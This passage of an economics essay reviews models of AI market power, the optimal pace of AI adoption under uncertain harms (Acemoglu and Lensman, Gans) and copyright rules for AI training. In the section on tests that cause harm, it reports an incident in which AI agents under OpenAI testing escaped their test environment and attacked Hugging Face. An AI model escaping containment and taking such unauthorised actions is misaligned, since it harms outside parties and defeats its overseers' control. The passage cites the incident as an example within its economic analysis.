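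Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh (2025), in *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?*, give partial support. In their model, improvements in AI favour firms that already have a lot of data, but access to processed data lets firms with less computing power compete.

Kasy's point that one person's data reveals things about others complicates the remedy. Newcomers should benefit, because they can learn the same patterns from different people's data and don't need the leader's records. But when people sell their data, some of the loss of privacy falls on others. A busy data market could therefore weaken the leading AI firms while revealing information about many people who sold nothing.

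### Computing power, talent and scale

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, study the companies that make large general-purpose models, and treat data as only one of three essential inputs, along with computing power and talent. They worry mostly about scale, because a developer pays for training once, however many customers it has. If training costs $1 billion, a company with ten million customers must recover $100 from each, and one with a million must recover $1,000. Trade in data would not remove the larger company's advantage, which lets it charge less or spend more on its next model, and the market may tip towards it.

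The scaling laws that Kasy wants economists to use support the same conclusion, since a newcomer that bought a leader's entire data set would still need the computers to train on it. But these laws also show diminishing returns. Each further improvement takes a much larger increase in data and computing power, which makes it expensive for a leader to pull far ahead. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, which published Kasy's essay on the means of prediction, also counts expertise as an input and describes market power as intrinsic to the technology.

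### Competition among AI developers by 2026

The market has so far become more competitive. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than twenty months. Ratings implied that users would prefer the top model's answer to the second-ranked model's only about 55% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Meta was giving its Llama models away, which it could afford because it makes its money from advertising.

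According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and included newcomers from the United States and China. Better models also became available at lower prices. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, or dominated by a few firms, because entry is so expensive.

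Neither account fits this perfectly. Eight developers reached the frontier, which suggests that refusing to sell training data isn't enough to keep rivals out. Gans could answer that much of the text came from the open web, so newcomers didn't need to buy it from a competitor. His account would then apply better to predictions that rely on private records, such as medical or purchase histories.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a top-three model within seventeen months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. But xAI also benefited from its close relationship with Musk's social network X, so its example doesn't separate the two explanations.

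Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments for their models to practise in, rather than to collect the most data. A company can build such an environment without access to a rival's records, which weakens the case that trade in existing data is decisive. The company still needs skilled people and a lot of computing power, as Korinek and Vipra's account would suggest. Goldstein and Salib add that a little market power might be good in such an innovative industry.

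Low prices are weaker evidence against Korinek and Vipra than they seem. A company that charges only what it costs to run a model never recovers the cost of training it, so some of the eight leading developers may eventually merge or leave the market. The number of developers is also a poor guide to their market shares, on which the OECD found data hard to obtain. The evidence does show that an early technical lead was much less durable than it seemed in 2023.

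The price of AI affects even people who never buy it directly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton model AI as an input that firms import at a price, and ask when AI that displaces workers leaves those workers worse off. Suppose AI saves a firm $10 in wages on each product. If competition keeps the price of the AI at $2 per product, the firm can pass up to $8 on to its customers. If a dominant seller charges $9, the firm still adopts the AI and the same workers lose their jobs, but the firm has only $1 left to lower the price of what those workers buy.

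## Harm, copyright and regulation

Firms that adopt AI can harm people who had no part in the decision. Gans's policy chapters cover market power, collusion, privacy, intellectual property, misinformation, bias and discrimination, the regulation of adoption, and behavioural and social effects. For both adoption and copyright, regulators have to choose rules before anyone knows how much harm AI will do.

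### The case for adopting slowly

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu signed it, and later published a formal argument for caution with his colleague Todd Lensman.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, a disaster has some chance of happening each year, so each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever happen. If one happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage.

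In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. If one occurs, half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back, and they suffer damage of one to five times what they produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

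A better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because more of its benefit lies in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little. Under the formula, adoption of the better technology starts earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but finishes more slowly. But if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

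In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt AI too early because they ignore part of the harm to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider temporarily banning AI in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

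### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how little AI it uses. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that society might learn something from early adoption.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) uses "lab learning" for the assumption that harms can be discovered before real use, and argues that many appear only in real use. A short test in schools might show that chatbots make essays hard to assess and students less motivated, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025,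 and the journal's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, explains that a pause is useful only if people can learn about the harms during it.

In Gans's two-period model, a regulator chooses in each period what share of the economy uses AI. Full use brings a benefit, b, per period. AI is harmful with probability h, in which case full use also causes damage, d, which is larger than b. The regulator values second-period payoffs at a fraction, δ, of first-period ones. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy using it, so full use always reveals the harm.

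With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a regulator who can't learn anything should allow AI only if 1 − 4h is at least zero, so h can be at most 0.25.

If adoption is reversible, a regulator who allows full use can withdraw AI in the second period if it proves harmful. The expected payoff is 1 − 4h in the first period plus 0.9(1 − h) in the second. The total is positive when h is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 0.39. At h = 0.35, the regulator accepts an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period to find out whether AI is safe, because the expected gain of 0.585 in the second makes adoption worth 0.185 overall.

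If adoption is irreversible, whoever adopts in the first period must keep using AI in the second, so discovering a harm helps only those who waited. If a share x of the economy adopts in the first period, the chance of discovering a harm is x, and the share that can still avoid it is 1 − x. The value of learning is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), which is highest when half of the economy adopts. The best first-period share is 1/2 + (b − hd)/(2δh(d − b)), capped at 1, until h reaches about 0.286. Beyond that, it is better not to adopt at all.

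| Chance of harm (h) | First-period use without learning | With learning by doing, reversible | With learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Irreversibility makes an optimist who would have allowed AI everywhere hold some back, while a moderate pessimist who would have allowed none now allows some in order to learn. These limits follow from Gans's payoffs, but the formulas printed in his January 2024 draft give higher limits, about 0.61 for reversible adoption and 0.33 for irreversible adoption. The draft seems to contain algebra errors, including a minus sign in place of the plus in d + δb. The journal version may correct them.

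### When waiting is better

Gans doesn't show that regulators should prefer learning by doing when a good lab is available. At h = 0.35, a regulator could allow no AI in the first period, let a lab test it, and adopt it in the second period if the lab finds no harm. This is worth more than 0.185 if the lab would catch a real harm more than about 58% of the time. When adoption is irreversible, even the optimist with h = 0.20 does better by waiting for the lab than by learning from partial adoption if that rate is above about 47%. Much of the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore about how well tests can detect harm, which probably differs between a medical device and a social network, for example.

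A small trial falls between the two. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either release an algorithm immediately or try it in a restricted setting, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In the main model of an earlier version (2023), they assume that a trial is equally informative no matter how few people take part. In Gans's model, a trial covering 5% of the economy would catch a harm only 5% of the time. At h = 0.35, the trial would have to catch the harm about 60% of the time to be better than full adoption.

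In a 2024 newspaper column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments. The advice is sensible but fits awkwardly with his model, in which small experiments reveal very little and reversible adoption should be all or nothing. It would fit better if some harms showed up quickly in a few schools or hospitals and others only after most people had adopted AI.

### Acting on bad news

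The case for learning by doing also depends on the regulator being able to withdraw a harmful AI once the harm appears. Gans assumes that withdrawal is immediate and complete. If it sometimes fails because firms lobby against it or users refuse to give up the product, then at h = 0.35 adoption stops being worthwhile once the chance of a successful withdrawal falls below about 80%.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to remove chatbots even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans notes in his column that governments eventually banned leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants, but that social media's possible effects on children have no simple regulatory fix because the platforms are everywhere. He therefore wants governments to make AI adoption easier to reverse. In the paper, he also discusses a 2023 proposal by Hadfield and Clark for licensed private regulators,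 who would compete to meet safety targets set by governments and might respond faster.

Governments can also prepare to reduce the damage. Retraining programmes would help people who lose their jobs, and an archive with tamper-proof dates would help historians expose faked records. Such measures make AI safer to adopt, but they make it less important to learn whether it is harmful. At h = 0.20, with reversible adoption, reducing d from 4 to 2 cuts the value of learning from 0.54 to 0.18. Gans concludes that spending on protection and speeding up adoption to learn are partly substitutes.

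Another problem is that his model has only one regulator. If countries can learn from each other's experience with AI, each has an incentive to let the others go first. Learning by doing could then be too slow for the world as a whole, even while firms that ignore the harm they cause adopt AI too quickly.

### Tests that cause harm, and harms that end the experiment

Learning in the lab takes time in Gans's model but causes no damage. An incident in July 2026 showed that lab testing can cause damage. Several AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The research institute METR found that roughly 700 AI agents took part in the attack over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face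 in hacking incident*, 2026).

The incident supports both sides to some extent. The test revealed dangerous behaviour before customers had to experience it, as lab learning should. But it harmed an outside company, so the lab was less separate from the real world than either model assumes. A risky test can still be worthwhile. At h = 0.35, a lab that always detected the harm would be worth 0.585, compared with 0.185 for immediate adoption. Testing would therefore remain the better choice as long as its expected damage was below 0.4, a tenth of the damage from one period of full use.

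The argument for learning by doing weakens much more if the damage could be catastrophic. Raising d from 4 to 1,000 to represent this lowers the limit for reversible adoption from 39% to about 0.2%. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. Anyone who accepts a figure even close to that, and thinks ordinary adoption could cause the catastrophe, can't use Gans's model to justify going faster. What people learn in the first period also has no value if they don't survive to use it in the second.

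Gans mostly sets this case aside. In a footnote, he attributes fears of catastrophe mainly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than today's "prediction machines". *Economic Policy* likewise presents the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman as one about non-existential risks. This is a reasonable limit for a paper about misinformation or job losses. But the distinction was easier to draw in early 2024 than after the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions that nobody would normally describe as giving a person a prediction. A system can cause serious harm without matching people at everything, so a regulator would need to know what it can do and how much access it has, whether or not it counts as AGI.

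Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, criticises the field more broadly. In a 2025 review of seven books on AI by social scientists, he praises their account of AI as a fall in the cost of prediction but finds that they offer little guidance on the transformative scenarios that many AI researchers consider plausible. The books, listed in *Kevin Bryan on the economic impacts of AI* (2025), include *Prediction Machines* and *Power and Prediction*, but not Gans's textbook, which came out later. Some of the criticism probably still applies to the textbook, because it focuses on firms and industries. Bryan also asks which early warning signs of harm or very rapid growth people should measure. That question matters for Gans's model, which assumes that the regulator will recognise a harm when it appears.

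### Training on other people's work

Dealing with harm after it occurs is more promising in copyright, because much of the harm is lost income, which a court can order a developer to repay. AI developers have trained language models and image generators on enormous amounts of copyrighted work, often without permission. In 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and showed that certain prompts could make its models reproduce articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that such copying was a rare failure and that its models learned from a broad range of material, much as people do.

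*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans 2024) models many creators and one AI developer. Creators choose how much to invest in the quality of their work, and the developer chooses how good to make its AI. Training on high-quality work makes a good AI cheaper to build. But users can sometimes get a creator's work from the AI instead of buying it, which Gans calls leakage. Nobody knows how much a particular creator will lose until the AI is in use. Gans assumes that the developer can't negotiate licences beforehand, since a single data set may contain hundreds of thousands of books.

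A publisher might earn $100,000 without leakage and $70,000 with it. If copyright doesn't cover training, the developer trains the AI on the publisher's books and the publisher loses $30,000. If copyright fully covers training, the publisher keeps the $100,000, but the developer leaves the books out and the AI is worse or more expensive to build. Gans's third option lets the developer train on everything but requires it to repay the lost profits of any creator whose losses turn out to be above a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the publisher would receive $30,000, and a photographer who lost 5% would receive nothing.

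Gans compares this to fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. His version gives creators more reason to invest than having no copyright, and the developer can still use all of their work. A lower threshold improves creators' incentives further, as long as the developer can afford the damages, but small claims may cost more to settle than they are worth. Guerreiro and colleagues identify a similar weakness in charging developers for harm afterwards, because a developer will ignore any damage beyond what it could be made to pay.

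The choice between full copyright and none depends on how much the AI leaks. In Gans's worked version, no copyright is better if γ, a measure of how useful the creators' work is for training, exceeds L²/(2(1 − L)), where L is the average leakage. If L is 0.5, γ must exceed 0.25, a level at which training on the work reduces the developer's costs by only about 3%. The threshold is this low because the example assumes the AI is worth eight times as much as all the original work, after costs, so the threshold shouldn't guide policy without better estimates. The general relationship is more useful, because it shows that the case for restricting training becomes much weaker if developers can stop their systems from reproducing the works they learned from.

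Gans counts only the sales that creators lose because the AI reproduces their own work. An illustrator may also lose commissions because clients can generate new pictures in a similar style, even if no new picture copies an existing one. That loss isn't leakage, so Gans's rule wouldn't compensate the illustrator for it. His conclusions change when a developer relies on a few identifiable sources and can negotiate with their owners. Copyright protection can then be desirable, especially if training happens after the negotiations.

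### Owning what AI produces

Copyright law also raises the question of whether anyone owns AI-generated text and images. In *Gans and Doctorow on AI Copyright*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok says he especially enjoyed the textbook's chapter on intellectual property, which models copyright in training and in production and how the two interact. He calls the book the first textbook of AI, as far as he knows, and notes that Gans generally explores ways of thinking without drawing conclusions.

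Tabarrok thinks AI should not have to pay to read books any more than a person does, and that AI-generated works should not receive copyright for now. He takes the second idea from the writer Cory Doctorow, who supports the US Copyright Office's position that only human creative work qualifies for copyright. Doctorow argues that a right to charge for training would mostly benefit large companies such as the picture agency Getty Images, which could collect the money and still replace its photographers. If nobody can own AI-generated pictures, a company that wants exclusive rights has to pay people to do creative work.

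The comparison with human readers does not by itself settle how copyright law should treat AI. Gans's paper uses similar examples, such as a teacher who learns economics from textbooks and then teaches it. In his model, copyright law need not restrict the teacher, because teaching takes few sales from the textbooks' authors. The same reasoning would exempt an AI tutor with a similarly small effect on sales, but not a chatbot that supplied whole chapters to millions of students.

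Combining free training with no ownership of the output could work well. Free training makes AI better and cheaper, which encourages companies to replace artists, while the lack of ownership discourages it. How much this protects artists depends on how much their clients value exclusive rights. A film studio would lose a great deal if anyone could legally copy its films, so it has a strong reason to keep employing people. A restaurant that needs a picture for this week's menu has little reason to care if others copy it.
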